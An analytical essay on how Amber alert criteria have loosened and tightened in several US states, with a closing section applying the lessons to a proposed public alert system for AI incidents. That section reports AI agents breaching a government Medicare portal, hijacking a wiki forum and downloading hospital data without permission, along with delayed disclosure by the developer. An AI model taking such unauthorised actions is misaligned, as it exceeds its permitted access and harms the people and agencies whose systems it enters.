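The national totals hide large changes within states. Michigan issued 30 alerts in 2006, more than any other state. It issued none in 2022, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's *2022 AMBER Alert Report* (2023), and two in 2023. Texas issued 26 alerts in 2006, 31 in 2022 and 49 in 2023.

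CBS News Texas reported that the number of Amber alerts in Texas tripled between 2016 and 2024, to 54. A 2023 state law made alerts easier to request and may explain some of the later increase. But the number had already risen by about 70 percent by 2022, and police may have become more willing to ask for alerts, or the state more willing to approve them.

The content of the Texas alerts also suggests a low threshold. CBS News Texas reviewed more than 200 of them from a five-year period and found that 48 percent had no vehicle information. The national figure for 2023, excluding hoaxes and unfounded cases, was 25 percent. Alerts do not have to include a vehicle description, and some abductors have no car, but this seems unlikely to explain why the Texas figure is so much higher.

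Michigan is harder to interpret. State police there denied all 12 requests they received between June 2019 and June 2020. Most concerned runaways or family abductions, so the denials appear to reflect strict use of the criteria. The decline between the 2006 and 2022 totals could have come from stricter officials, changes to the written plan, or police who stopped asking, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. All five requests from Flint between 2017 and mid-2022 failed, which might well discourage a department from making more.

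The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children wrote in its *Statement to Correct and Respond to the Associated Press Story* (2008) that police in some states activated alerts more often than the proposed standards would suggest, and police in others less often. It defended this variation as a result of the program being voluntary and run by local police.

### Why family abductions are a poor measure of drift

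None of the Justice Department's recommended criteria depends on who the abductor is, though its guidelines called abductions by strangers the most dangerous and "primary to the mission of an Amber Alert." Daniels told Hargrove that the department had deliberately not limited alerts to abductions by strangers, because "there are plenty of cases in which parental abduction is dangerous." In 2004, half of the alerts were for children taken by relatives, many in custody disputes. Critics often cite the large share of family abductions as proof that police have strayed from the program's purpose, but an abduction by a relative can meet the recommended criteria.

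Of the 29 children found dead after alerts between 2019 and 2023, nine were in cases that police first treated as family abductions and seven in nonfamily ones. KSL describes a case in Riverdale, Utah, where police found a woman dead in her home and her two children missing along with their father. A tip led police to the father in a canyon within hours of the alert, and the children came home safely. Prosecutors later charged him with aggravated murder. A rule against alerts for family abductions would have prevented an alert in that case.

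A rise in the share of alerts issued for family abductions could mean that police have become more willing to intervene in custody disputes, that more parents are threatening their children, or that police have issued fewer alerts for lost children and so raised the share of all other alerts. The third explanation fits part of the rise since 2006, because the number of family abduction alerts fell from 113 to 97 over that period.

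The other 13 of the 29 deaths were in the category of lost, injured or otherwise missing children. In 2006 this category accounted for 31 of the 261 alerts but five of the nine deaths. Police are least able to show that an abduction has occurred in these cases, so the criteria are most likely to rule out an alert. Alerts might not have saved these children, however. Caruso and colleagues examined 29 deaths from a slightly different period, 2017 to 2021. In 13 of them, the killer, usually a parent, had lied about an abduction or disappearance, and the child was already dead when the alert went out. Three other children had wandered off and drowned.

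### Whether police skip the danger criterion

Critics most often accuse police of skipping the requirement that the child be in imminent danger. John Bischoff of the National Center told NBC Connecticut that this is the most important criterion. It is also the hardest to check because, unlike confirming a child's age, it requires police to predict what, for example, an angry father will do in the next six hours.

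Some indirect evidence suggests that police skip the requirement that a child be in imminent danger. Police admitted to Hargrove that they sometimes struggled to prove this when the child was with a parent. In California, where family abductions accounted for 64 percent of alerts in 2004, the state coordinator said he referred questions about such alerts to the local police, who had sworn that each case met the criteria. In 2023, custody was the main motive in 55 of the 155 alerts that were neither hoaxes nor unfounded. In another 15, someone had stolen a car with a child inside, probably without meaning to take the child.

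An abductor's motive does not determine whether a child is in danger, though. The Columbus car thief may have wanted only the car, but she left one of the twins in his car seat in an airport parking lot about 70 miles away, in December. The National Center cautions that its list of motives leaves out other reasons police may have had for thinking a child was in danger.

The 2006 report gives slightly more direct evidence. For 36 of the 215 children in the police database, an officer had noted a specific threat, such as a weapon, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, or a threat to kill. The other 179 entries had no such note. If police had evidence of imminent danger in most cases, they rarely recorded it where other officers would look for it. But they weren't required to record it there, so the missing notes don't show how often police issued alerts that didn't meet the criteria.

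Police also sometimes apply the danger criterion too strictly and issue an alert too late. The AMBER Advocate's *On the Front Lines* describes the case of Noah, a boy who came home alive. The case began as a custodial dispute. Investigators started work within hours but did not issue an alert until several days after the first report. By then they had learned of an abduction plan, guns and an improper relationship with a teenage girl.

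### Griffin's case that the alerts rarely save anyone

Timothy Griffin, a criminologist at the University of Nevada, Reno, has studied Amber alerts for nearly two decades and doubts that they protect children from serious harm. His research is also relevant to the danger criterion, because alerts that meet it should often involve children in real danger.

Griffin (2010), in *Empirical Examination of AMBER Alert Successes*, analyzed 333 publicized successes. Few of them clearly involved a threat to the child's life, and most of the abductors were relatively benign. These findings are more damaging than they would be from an ordinary sample, because program supporters presumably publicized their most impressive cases.

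Griffin, Williams and Kadleck (2022), in *AMBER Alert Effectiveness Reexamined*, studied 472 alerts issued in the United States and Canada between 2012 and 2015. They took the details of each case from news reports and used logistic regression to estimate how different factors related to the odds of a child's safe return. The abductor's relationship to the child was the important predictor, rather than the alert's performance.

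Griffin and colleagues then compared safely recovered children whom an alert had helped to find with those for whom the alert had made no difference. If alerts were rescuing children from dangerous people, the first group should have contained more dangerous cases, but the groups looked alike on the factors they could measure. They concluded that neither group had faced much risk.

The comparison is clever, but it depends on what reporters chose to include. A reporter may mention that the abductor was the child's father but leave out his threats. The study also has little power to detect rare rescues. If alerts saved the life of one child in every 200, a sample of this size would contain two or three such children, and they would barely affect the averages.

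Griffin also argues that alerts often come too late. FBI research from 2011 found that when abductors murder a child, they do so within three hours of the disappearance in about three-quarters of cases. Of the 122 alerts in 2023 with known times, police issued only 49 within three hours of the first report, which may itself come well after the disappearance. The alert for Nalani Johnson, a toddler abducted in Pennsylvania in 2019, took more than two hours, which the state's coordinator said was faster than most. Police caught the abductor within 20 minutes of the alert, but Nalani was dead.

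Griffin therefore calls the program "crime control theater." Jessup and Miller (2015), in *Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes*, define the term as a response to crime that creates "the appearance, but not the fact, of crime control." They list four features: the policy is a reaction to a moral panic, people accept it without question, supporters appeal to mythic stories, and it fails in practice. Amber alerts arose from public outrage over one murder. But a policy can have the first three features and still work, so the criticism depends on whether the alerts fail in practice. Jessup and Miller also raise the possibility that an abductor who sees an alert might kill the child to destroy the evidence, though any publicity could have the same effect.

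### What the official count of recoveries means

The Justice Department answers critics by pointing to the children recovered. By the end of 2025, its Office of Justice Programs had credited the alerts with 1,312 recoveries, at least 252 of them through phone alerts. When the count was about 1,200, Bischoff told NBC Connecticut that those children would "beg to differ" with the critics.

An alert counts as a success only if a child came home safely as a direct result of it. In 2023 the National Center credited alerts in 49 of 185 cases, and those 49 involved 67 children. In 13 cases, people who had seen the alert spotted the vehicle. In 11, the abductor heard the alert and released the child, and in another 11 the abductor contacted police or gave in to someone who had seen it. This is good evidence that alerts help police find children, and find them sooner, but it doesn't show how many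 would otherwise have died. An abductor who gives up a child on hearing an alert may have been deterred by it or may never have intended any harm, and no one can tell which from the outcome.

The National Center's count of cases in which an alert helped is also probably too low for 2022. It credited alerts in only 16 cases that year, but when Caruso and colleagues contacted police about alerts from six months of 2022, officers credited the alert in 20 of the 80 cases they answered questions about. Better records may therefore explain part of the apparent rise in the share of alerts credited, from 9 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in 2023.

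Officials also say the alerts deter abductors. The National Center admitted in its 2008 statement that it could not prove this empirically. Total alerts have fallen since then, but that could be because police apply the criteria more strictly just as easily as because there are fewer abductions.

Bischoff's stronger reply to Griffin is that researchers have the benefit of hindsight. Police have to decide on what they know at the time, and a child who comes home unharmed may still have seemed to be in mortal danger when the alert went out. This is a fair objection to using Griffin's results as a measure of alerts that didn't meet the criteria, but it doesn't rebut the finding that most of the successful alerts probably didn't save lives.

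The recovery count has another weakness as a way to detect drift. It includes every child an alert helped to find, whether or not the case met the criteria. An agency that judges itself by recoveries will therefore see the benefits of looser practice but not the harm done when people start ignoring alerts, which appears only in opt-out rates and surveys.

### When strict use leads to refusal

In July 2015, two-year-old King Walker disappeared from a house in Gary, Indiana, with his aunt Diamond Bynum, who was 21 and had serious intellectual disabilities. The family told police that she could not care for him. Gary police requested an Amber alert the same day, and the state turned it down with the note "Does not meet criteria." Both were still missing when Caruso and colleagues wrote about the case in 2023.

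The refusal was probably correct under Indiana's written criteria, which require police to confirm an abduction. The coordinator who took over the program in 2019 guessed that officials had not considered the case an abduction. But King's grandfather said Gary police told him the reason was that they needed a license plate number, which the criteria don't require.

The sergeant in Columbus had a similar worry. Michigan's coordinator listed the type of vehicle, its license plate and its direction of travel among the things his office knows when it issues an alert. A plate makes an alert more useful, and officers who see one in most successful requests may come to treat it as a requirement. But of the 155 alerts in 2023 that were neither hoaxes nor unfounded, 57 had no plate number. If enough officers believe in this unwritten rule, some will never make requests that the state would have approved,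 and those missing requests won't appear in any record of refusals.

Most plans exclude runaways, so an officer who records a missing child as a runaway has in effect decided against an alert. Advocates told NBC Connecticut that police apply the label too readily to Black children. Caruso and colleagues found that Black children made up about 37 percent of both missing-child reports and Amber alerts between 2017 and 2021, which suggests no overall shortfall in alerts for them. But most missing-child reports concern runaways, while more than half of the children in the 2023 alerts, excluding hoaxes and unfounded cases, were under five. Equal shares could therefore still hide unequal treatment of similar cases.

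In October 2023, five-year-old Prince McCree went missing in Milwaukee. Local police asked for an alert, but the Wisconsin Justice Department refused because too little was known about a suspect. Prince's body was found in a dumpster the next day. An alert might have come too late for him, as it did for Nalani Johnson. But police could have described Prince to the public, and an official who read "enough descriptive information" more broadly could have approved the request under the same criteria.

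## How Amber criteria are rewritten after a missed case, and what Skylar's Law changed

When a child dies after police have refused an alert, the family often asks lawmakers to change the criteria. Wisconsin's Prince Act, for example, is named after Prince McCree. A new law can move the threshold much further than one officer's judgment can, because it applies to every later case in the state.

West Virginia passed Skylar's Law in 2013. The first version of the bill would have opened Amber alerts to missing children who had not been abducted. The version that passed did not, though people often cite it as the law that made this change.

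### The death of Skylar Neese

Around midnight on July 6, 2012, sixteen-year-old Skylar Neese slipped out of her home in Star City, West Virginia, and got into a car with two of her best friends. The friends drove her about 30 miles and stabbed her to death. About 12 hours later, her parents noticed she was gone, and they called the police when they learned she had not turned up for work. Officers watched surveillance video of her leaving, classified her as a runaway, and did not ask the state police for an Amber alert. One of the friends confessed six months later.

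West Virginia had four criteria for an alert. Police had to believe someone had abducted the child, the child had to be 17 or younger and possibly in danger of death or serious injury, and there had to be enough information for an alert to help. Skylar met the age criterion, but police had no sign of an abduction. In *Skylar's Law*, an academic study of how the bill passed, Pason points out that no alert could have saved her, because she was dead before her parents knew she was missing. But her family and friends believed one might have, and they petitioned to change the policy.

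### Three versions of the bill

West Virginia Legislature's *Expanding the Amber Alert Plan; "Skylar's Law"* (2013), a bill that delegates introduced on February 14, offered an alternative to the abduction criterion. A child would also qualify if someone had reported them missing, "regardless of circumstance," and nobody who knew the child could work out where they were.

The bill kept the other three criteria, so even this version would not have made every missing child eligible. In practice it might have come close, because West Virginia requires only that a child "may be in danger," a weaker standard than the imminent danger in the federal recommendations. A police officer could say that almost any teenager who had been out all night met West Virginia's standard.

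The bill's findings also stretched a claim about abducted children to cover other missing children. They stated that a child whom police did not find within two to four hours was unlikely to be found alive if abducted, or to return safely if missing for another reason. The second part can't be true in general, since most missing-child reports concern runaways, and most runaways come home.

By March 22 the House Finance Committee had replaced the text with a substitute that restored the abduction criterion and added a duty to refer cases to the state police. The House passed the bill five days later, and both chambers approved the final version on April 12, by 98 to 0 in the House and 34 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Expanding the Amber Alert Plan; "Skylar's Law"* (2013).

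The enacted law keeps the same four criteria but adds a reporting requirement. When local police suspect that a child is missing or abducted, they must call the state police communications center "in the initial stages" of the investigation. The center then contacts the Amber coordinator, who decides whether the case meets the criteria.

This change is useful because an officer who wrongly labels a child a runaway, or wrongly believes an alert requires a license plate, may never request one. Under Skylar's Law the officer has to call anyway, and someone who knows the criteria makes the decision. If local police had been failing to refer cases that qualified, the law could lead to more alerts without any change in the threshold. It would not have produced an alert for Skylar, because the coordinator would have applied the same criteria and a camera had recorded her leaving by choice.

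The duty is loosely worded, though. The section sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for an agency that doesn't call.

### How people came to misdescribe the law

The Legislature helped spread the mistake. On March 27, when the House passed the bill, the Legislature announced in a blog post, *House Passes Skylar's Law, Bill 2453* (2013), that the bill would include children reported missing "regardless of circumstance," although the committee had already removed that provision. The post's wording is almost identical to an explanatory note at the end of the February bill, so the writer probably copied the note without checking the new text. The bill also kept its original title, "Expanding the Amber Alert Plan," though it no longer expanded the criteria.

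National coverage repeated the earlier goal. TODAY's *Parents help expand Amber Alerts for teens* described a bill to make every child aged 17 or under eligible, whatever the circumstances of the disappearance. That fairly describes what Skylar's parents wanted, but the headline will naturally lead readers to assume they got it.

Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia proposed a second, federal Skylar's Law to set up a national network of advisories for missing children who don't meet the Amber criteria, according to WQBE's *Manchin introduces Skylar's Law*. The bill would have created a separate notice and left the Amber criteria unchanged.

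West Virginia has not loosened its criteria since. The state code, as given in the West Virginia Legislature's *Activation of Amber Alert*, still had the 2013 wording in July 2026. Skylar's Law did not drop the abduction criterion, so it is not evidence that states do so after a famous case.

Pason worries that naming a law after a victim also lets the public assume it would prevent a similar crime. Parents in West Virginia could easily believe that a missing teenager now qualifies for an alert, and learn otherwise only when their own child goes missing.

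Pason's study also covers the House Judiciary Committee hearing at which Skylar's father, Dave Neese, testified. It argues that the hearing turned from an assessment of the bill into a commemoration of Skylar, which ended the discussion, and that legislators gave a parent's testimony more weight than expert knowledge. The study's skepticism is not surprising, since one of Pason's co-authors is Timothy Griffin, the criminologist who calls Amber alerts "crime control theater." It may be right about the hearing, but it does not explain the outcome very well, because somebody persuaded the Legislature to keep the abduction criterion despite the emotion in the room and a unanimous vote.

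### Michigan narrows its criteria in 2017

Michigan moved in the opposite direction without a named victim. Until the end of 2016, according to ABC57's *Michigan State Police revise AMBER alert plan, effective January*, a missing child under 17 could qualify in any of four ways:

- having a severe disability that prevented the child from caring for himself or herself
- being the victim of a kidnapping
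- being with someone who had a specific kind of criminal history
- having been abducted by a parent without custody

From January 1, 2017, police could issue an Amber Alert only if a child had been abducted and was in danger of serious injury or death, and if there was enough information for the public to help. Children who had wandered off no longer qualified. For them, police could instead issue an Endangered Missing Advisory, a lower-tier notice sent to local newspapers and broadcasters.

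State law let the Michigan State Police set the policy, so the department could make this change without a vote. Its director, Colonel Kriste Kibbey Etue, wanted to reserve the alerts for "only the most dire of circumstances," according to FOX 17's *State police issue changes to Amber Alert system for 2017* (2016). Detective Sergeant Sarah Krebs, the state's Amber coordinator, said in Government Technology's *Too Many Amber Alerts?* that strictly following the old criteria could have produced an alert every day.

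Michigan actually issued 10 alerts in 2016, less than 3 percent of that number. The written criteria must have been much looser than the practice, and the rewrite brought the two closer together. But the rewrite cannot be the main cause of the long decline in Michigan's alerts since 2006, because two-thirds of the drop came before the new criteria took effect.

Phones were a major reason for the change. Michigan had previously sent phone alerts only if police had a license plate number. Under the new policy every Amber alert went to phones, and officials looked for ways to limit how often they woke an entire district at 3 a.m. Bob Lowery of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children warned of "car alarm syndrome," in which people stop looking up because the noise is so common.

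The policy was also looser in two respects. It dropped the license plate requirement, which made phone alerts easier to send for cases that still qualified, and it raised the age limit to include 17-year-olds. Krebs defended the higher age limit by saying that older teenagers "make poor choices at times."

In Michigan Public's *Changes coming to Michigan's Amber Alert system* (2017), Krebs also described the change as reserving alerts for children abducted by strangers. The new criteria, as ABC57 listed them, did not mention strangers. A police officer who heard Krebs, the coordinator, describe it that way could have concluded that an abduction by a parent never qualifies, and that misunderstanding mattered a great deal seven years later.

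### Utah puts a stricter rule into law

In December 2021, Utah police issued an Amber alert for four girls from South Jordan whose mother had taken them. A court had allowed her only supervised visits. The girls were safe. State Senator Todd Weiler complained on Twitter that police should not use Amber alerts for custody disputes between parents. *HB 266*, by the Libertas Institute, an advocacy group that supported stricter rules, says the alert reached hundreds of thousands of people.

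Representative Ryan Wilcox introduced a bill in January 2023. He argued that police had misused Amber alerts for runaways and custody cases, and that people had begun ignoring the alerts or turning them off. Wilcox told Beal-Cvetko, in *Is Utah overusing the Amber Alert system?*, that recent alerts had even needed a note saying the alert was real. The bill passed both chambers with no opposing votes four weeks after it was filed, and took effect on May 3.

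The Utah Legislature's bill *Amber Alert Amendments* (2023) requires police to confirm an abduction and believe there is a credible threat of imminent serious injury or death before issuing an alert. They must also have enough information about the child, the abductor or the circumstances for an alert to help. They may not issue an alert for a reported runaway, or for a child whom a parent has taken in a custody dispute, unless the dispute involves such a threat.

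The ban on custody cases adds less than its supporters suggested, because every alert already requires a threat to the child. The word "confirms" may matter more, because a Utah officer who takes it literally could delay an alert by hours.

The ban on alerts for runaways has no exception. According to Beal-Cvetko, Wilcox said that the bill had exceptions for custody or runaway cases if officers believed a child was at risk, but the text makes one only for custody cases. If police classify a 15-year-old as a runaway and then learn that she has gone to meet a dangerous man, they have to change the classification before they can send an alert.

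### Rowan's Act

In 2024, the father of Rowan Morey, a six-year-old from Michigan, failed to return him at the court-ordered time. Rowan's mother, Brandi Morey-Pols, spent 52 hours trying to get help. She testified that people repeatedly told her an Amber alert was almost impossible to get, according to MIRS's *Disabled Children, Custodial Kidnapping Eligible For AMBER Alerts Under Bills* (2025). Rowan's stepfather said he had told a sheriff in person that he feared a murder-suicide. The father killed Rowan and then himself.

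Edgar (2025), in *State House passes amber alert reform bills*, explained that Michigan did not treat a child as abducted if he was believed to be with a parent who had custody rights, even when that parent's time was over. Police therefore could not use the stepfather's warning to justify an alert. Because the case did not meet the abduction criterion, nobody needed to consider whether the child was in danger.

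Legislators Angela Rigas and Jerry Neyer introduced bills in May 2025 that became known as Rowan's Act. The vote history in MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4518 / 2026 Public Act 56* (2026) shows that the House passed the main bill 104 to 1 that September. The Senate passed its own version 35 to 1 in July 2026, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the act on July 23. It ended the abduction requirement after nine and a half years. Amber alerts in Michigan now cover all missing children believed to be in danger, including children with special needs, according to Michigan Public's *New laws to expand missing person alert, vulnerable adult protection* (2026).

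The version that the House passed went too far. MIRS had reported in August that the legislation would give police more discretion. But Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4518* (2025), as passed in September, said that police policy "must require" an alert for a missing child whom police believed to be in danger after a preliminary investigation. It also required an alert for any missing child with special needs, without mentioning danger or useful information.

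The House version of the bill defined special needs by reference to the rules for special education, which cover dyslexia and speech impairments as well as severe autism. It included people up to age 26 who had not finished high school. Read literally, it would have required an alert for a dyslexic 17-year-old who had stormed out after an argument. The Senate's substitute replaced this text before the final vote.

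Michigan could have made a narrower change by keeping its abduction criterion and adopting a definition like Utah's, which includes "detaining" a child without the permission of someone entitled to custody and expressly covers parents. Even under Utah's law, one of the strictest in the country, police could have sent an alert for Rowan if they had taken the stepfather's warning seriously. But the bill's sponsors also wanted to help children who wander off, and a new definition of abduction would not have covered them.

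Other states have loosened their rules in smaller ways. In 2013, Iowa removed the word "and" from its rule on descriptions, which can matter because a list joined by "and" fails if a single item is missing. A 2023 Texas law allows alerts before police have verified that a case meets the criteria, which lowers the certainty required even if the danger required stays the same.

### Teenagers who leave on their own

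Seventeen-year-old Hailey Buzbee left her home in Fishers, Indiana, in January 2026 after communicating with someone she had met through an online game. She was later found dead in Ohio. Her case did not qualify for an Amber alert, because nobody had taken her by force.

Carolyn Alvey, who led the Texas task force that created the Amber alert in 1996, wrote about the case to a local newspaper, The Reporter. In *Now is the time to strengthen the Amber Alert*, she argued that the criteria predate smartphones and online games. Adults now groom teenagers into leaving home voluntarily, so police may strongly believe that a girl is in danger and still be unable to send an alert.

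Alvey, who helped found the program, thinks its central criterion is out of date and advised revising the Amber statute. Indiana's lawmakers instead widened the Silver Alert, a separate notice, so that more missing children could qualify for it. Montgomery and Sandoval report in *Indiana lawmakers OK expanded alert criteria in response to Fishers teen's death* that the bill passed the Senate 46 to 0 and the House 96 to 0. Legislators wanted to include these children without overwhelming the alert system, 95.3 MNC reported.

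Oklahoma's House had taken a similar approach in 2013, after 16-year-old Jaray Wilson disappeared. Investigators suspected that traffickers might have taken her, but her parents said her case had been overlooked because she had run away before. News 9 (2013) reported that the House voted unanimously for a separate runaway alert in her name. Both states responded to a named victim's case without lowering the Amber threshold, so a famous case does not have to lead to looser criteria. But each case still led to a new or wider alert, and people who are tired of alerts may not distinguish between types.

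### Whether abduction should be required at all

The reformers have a good argument that alerts should depend on whether a child is in danger and whether the public can help. Abduction is only a rough sign of danger. Rowan was in mortal danger from his father, who had not abducted him in the legal sense. Hailey Buzbee was in danger even though she had left by choice, and a toddler beside a river is in danger even when no one else is involved.

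The record of deaths gives them some support, because nearly half of the children found dead after alerts between 2019 and 2023 were classified as lost, injured or otherwise missing. *Amber Alert*, by the child-safety advocacy group KlaasKids, calls the current system inflexible and says it "most certainly costs children their lives." The group wants alerts to cover children taken by a biological parent with severe mental illness, whether or not a car is involved.

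Krebs had answered part of this argument when Michigan tightened its rules. Krebs said that if a child is on foot in the woods, a local search works better than alerting a whole district, which does little good and can draw crowds that police don't want walking over the scene. Krebs also described a 2016 case in which police sent an alert for a girl who was with her mother and a known sex offender. Interviews led police to them in Florida, and Krebs concluded that the case had needed ordinary detective work rather than an alert.

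The argument about the woods is less persuasive when a child wanders where people can see him. Victoria Jones told Michigan legislators about her son Jermaine, a two-year-old with autism who wandered out of a house in October 2023 and drowned in a river. Several people later said they had seen him walking down the street. They had not known that anyone was looking for him. A message to phones in that neighborhood might have led one of them to call, depending on when they saw him, but alerting the rest of Michigan would have added almost nothing.

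That case is better evidence for quick local notices than for a lower Amber threshold. Michigan already had an advisory for children like Jermaine, but in 2017 it went to news organizations, and few people are watching the local news when a missing toddler walks past.

The more general reply to the reformers is that the abduction criterion excludes some children in danger, but also a very large number who will come home the same day. Without it, police would have to filter cases almost entirely by the danger criterion, which they find hardest to judge. If Michigan had sent an alert every day, as Krebs said its old criteria allowed, it would have issued almost twice as many in a year as the whole country did in 2024.

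How much this matters depends on what police count as danger. Counting a specific warning from a relative, like the one Rowan's stepfather gave, would admit few extra cases. West Virginia's wording, "may be in danger," would admit thousands if it were the only criterion. People will probably judge Michigan's reform by Rowan's case, but its effect on the number of alerts will come from ordinary runaways and late returns, where an officer has to guess whether the child is in danger.

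It is also unclear how many of the excluded children an alert would have saved. Skylar was dead before anyone noticed she was missing. Rowan was missing for much longer, and an alert might have led someone to his father's car, as happened in the Riverdale case in Utah. But if his father had already decided to kill him, the car might not have been found in time.

### Why a named child has so much influence

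The five changes for which the cause is clearest show a pattern.

| Change | What prompted it | Who decided | How long it took | Effect on the Amber criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skylar's Law, West Virginia, 2013 | Murder of Skylar Neese | Legislature | 8 weeks from introduction to passage | None, but police must refer cases early |
| Michigan policy, 2017 | Worry about overuse | State police | In force about two weeks after the announcement | Abduction always required, age limit raised |
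| HB 266, Utah, 2023 | Alerts for runaways and custody disputes | Legislature | 4 weeks from filing to passage | Confirmed abduction required, runaways excluded |
| HB 1303, Indiana, 2026 | Death of Hailey Buzbee | Legislature | One session | None, but more children qualify for a Silver Alert |
| Rowan's Act, Michigan, 2026 | Murder of Rowan Morey | Legislature | 13 months from introduction to passage | Abduction no longer required |

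Every attempt in this table to widen the alerts followed the death of a child whose name the public knew, but neither of the tightenings did. Children can also die because drivers have stopped reading alerts, but nobody can identify those children, and no parent can testify that a particular stranger would have paid attention if there had been fewer alerts that year.

Families also often campaign to get these laws passed. *What's in a Name?* (Fanarraga, 2020) examined 47 federal laws named after victims and enacted between 1990 and 2019. Of the 63 victims, 71 percent had campaigned for legislation themselves or had relatives who did. Four victims, including Amber Hagerman, had more than one law named after them, and all four families had campaigned.

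The sample contains only bills that passed, so these figures do not show that a campaign makes a bill more likely to pass. They also can't show how much influence a family had, because Fanarraga coded campaigning as yes or no from internet searches. The study concludes that in most cases legislators used a victim's name to advance an agenda they already had.

That explanation doesn't fit Rowan's Act especially well, since the act addressed the exact obstacle Rowan's mother had met. Skylar's Law is a harder case. Fanarraga describes some named laws as purely symbolic, with little practical effect, and Pason sees Skylar's Law as little more than a clarification of procedure. But the law did fix a real weakness, because it requires local police to call the state police, which they had failed to do for Skylar, although that failure didn't cause her death.

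The table also shows that overuse can provoke a response. Each needless alert does little harm, but phone alerts reach a very large number of people at once, and some of them complain to legislators. Utah's bill moved through the legislature faster than either Skylar's Law or Rowan's Act. Michigan's police acted when they were about to send every Amber alert to phones. The public had less reason to object before phone alerts began.

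The votes are a poor guide to which side has the better evidence. Utah's legislators tightened their criteria with no votes against, and Michigan's loosened theirs with one vote against in each chamber. Each bill addressed one kind of mistake, and neither legislature had a bill before it for the people harmed by the opposite mistake. Michigan's legislators would have found it difficult to oppose Rowan's mother, who hopes the act will become a model for the nation (Office of Governor Gretchen Whitmer, *Gov. Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bills to Keep Vulnerable Michiganders Safe*, 2026).

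Alert criteria are harder to change when they are set by statute than by policy. Michigan's police adopted the 2017 criteria as a policy and could have revised them at any time, including after Rowan's death. The 2026 criteria are in a statute, so if the number of alerts rises sharply, the police will have to ask legislators to narrow a law named after a murdered six-year-old. Utah's stricter criteria are also in a statute, which makes them similarly hard to loosen after the next missed case there.

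On the day she signed Rowan's Act, Whitmer also signed a law creating a statewide Silver Alert for missing seniors and vulnerable adults. The state police can send the alert directly to phones.

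## How to keep an AI alert's threshold from drifting

Amber alert thresholds have risen and fallen, through both police practice and rule changes. Officials running an AI alert would face some of the same pressures. The company with the best evidence of an AI incident may also prefer that the public never hears of it, a pressure that hardly exists in child abductions.

### Pressure to lower the threshold

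Fear of blame would affect AI alerts much as it affects Amber alerts. The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 harmed no patients, yet Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Albanese also said an inquiry would examine why Australia's own security agencies had failed to detect the breach. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologized and that its chief strategy officer was due to face a parliamentary committee. An official who saw this would be unlikely to think that withholding a doubtful report is the safest choice.

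OpenAI has since disclosed more. In early September, Reuters revealed that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). About two weeks later, OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19. The timing suggests that criticism sped up the disclosures, although OpenAI had started the page after the Hugging Face intrusion in July.

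An alert plan should not use a developer's severity labels. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that one incident OpenAI marked "critical" involved a model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. That label may be fair for safety research, but the incident did not require anyone to evacuate. If the alert criteria treated "critical" incidents as severe, OpenAI could change the public threshold by relabeling its own incidents.

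Tying the criteria to a reporting law carries a similar risk. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's reporting law covers too little because it defines frontier models by the resources used to train them, which leaves out many AI agents and freely downloadable models. They have a good case for wider reporting, but if an alert plan covered every "reportable incident," legislators who widened the law would also lower the alert threshold, perhaps without noticing.

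The number of possible incidents is already large. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios story that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models. If 20,000 such episodes a year reached the issuing authority, the strict criteria in the earlier worked example, which wrongly pass 0.2 percent of reports, would produce 40 false alerts a year. Most such episodes are presumably too trivial to come close to the threshold, but someone should still screen them before they reach a duty officer.

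Campaigners for stricter AI regulation may also want more alerts. Holly Elmore, who founded the advocacy group PauseAI US, argued in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025) that a small AI disaster would not change many minds by itself. Elmore expects the default outcome to be "confusion, misattribution, or normalizing the tragedy," so advocates have to teach people beforehand what such an event would mean. A government alert naming AI as the cause would be very useful to a campaign because it would reach every phone in a city and settle attribution within minutes.

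This pressure is still hypothetical. Elmore calls it callous to hope for disasters and does not propose public alerts, and no campaign group seems to have demanded an alert for a particular incident in 2026. If officials did send an alert to raise awareness, it would not meet the criteria, however worthy the cause, and companies could reasonably call the system political.

### Pressure to raise the threshold or delay an alert

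Developers have strong reasons to keep quiet about incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a closed discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, lists reputational damage, legal liability and regulatory scrutiny as downsides of disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company that pulls a risky model from the market may fall behind competitors that don't.

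In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 84 days after its agent entered the portal on June 18. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on nearly 100 pages of government emails and texts, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. So OpenAI took at most 55 days to discover the breach, then at least 29 to report it.

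According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it should have told the agencies sooner what it knew, but said it had wanted to finish investigating first. That motive is understandable, but waiting would be disastrous in a fast emergency. The longer part of the delay occurred because OpenAI had not noticed what its agent had done. Forlini found the same problem with three of the four incidents that OpenAI added to its page in October. All four happened in June, but the company learned of those three only in August or September. A duty to report would shorten only the delay after discovery.

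Blame can also make developers more secretive. The Australian inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Participants in The Future Society's discussion warned that punitive rules discourage disclosure, and that purely voluntary systems lead companies to underreport serious harm. A reasonable compromise might be to give heavy penalties to companies that report late, and light penalties or none to those that report promptly.

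Governments also delay. OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep and took until September 15 to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email, and the public heard two weeks after it. Information Age also found that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

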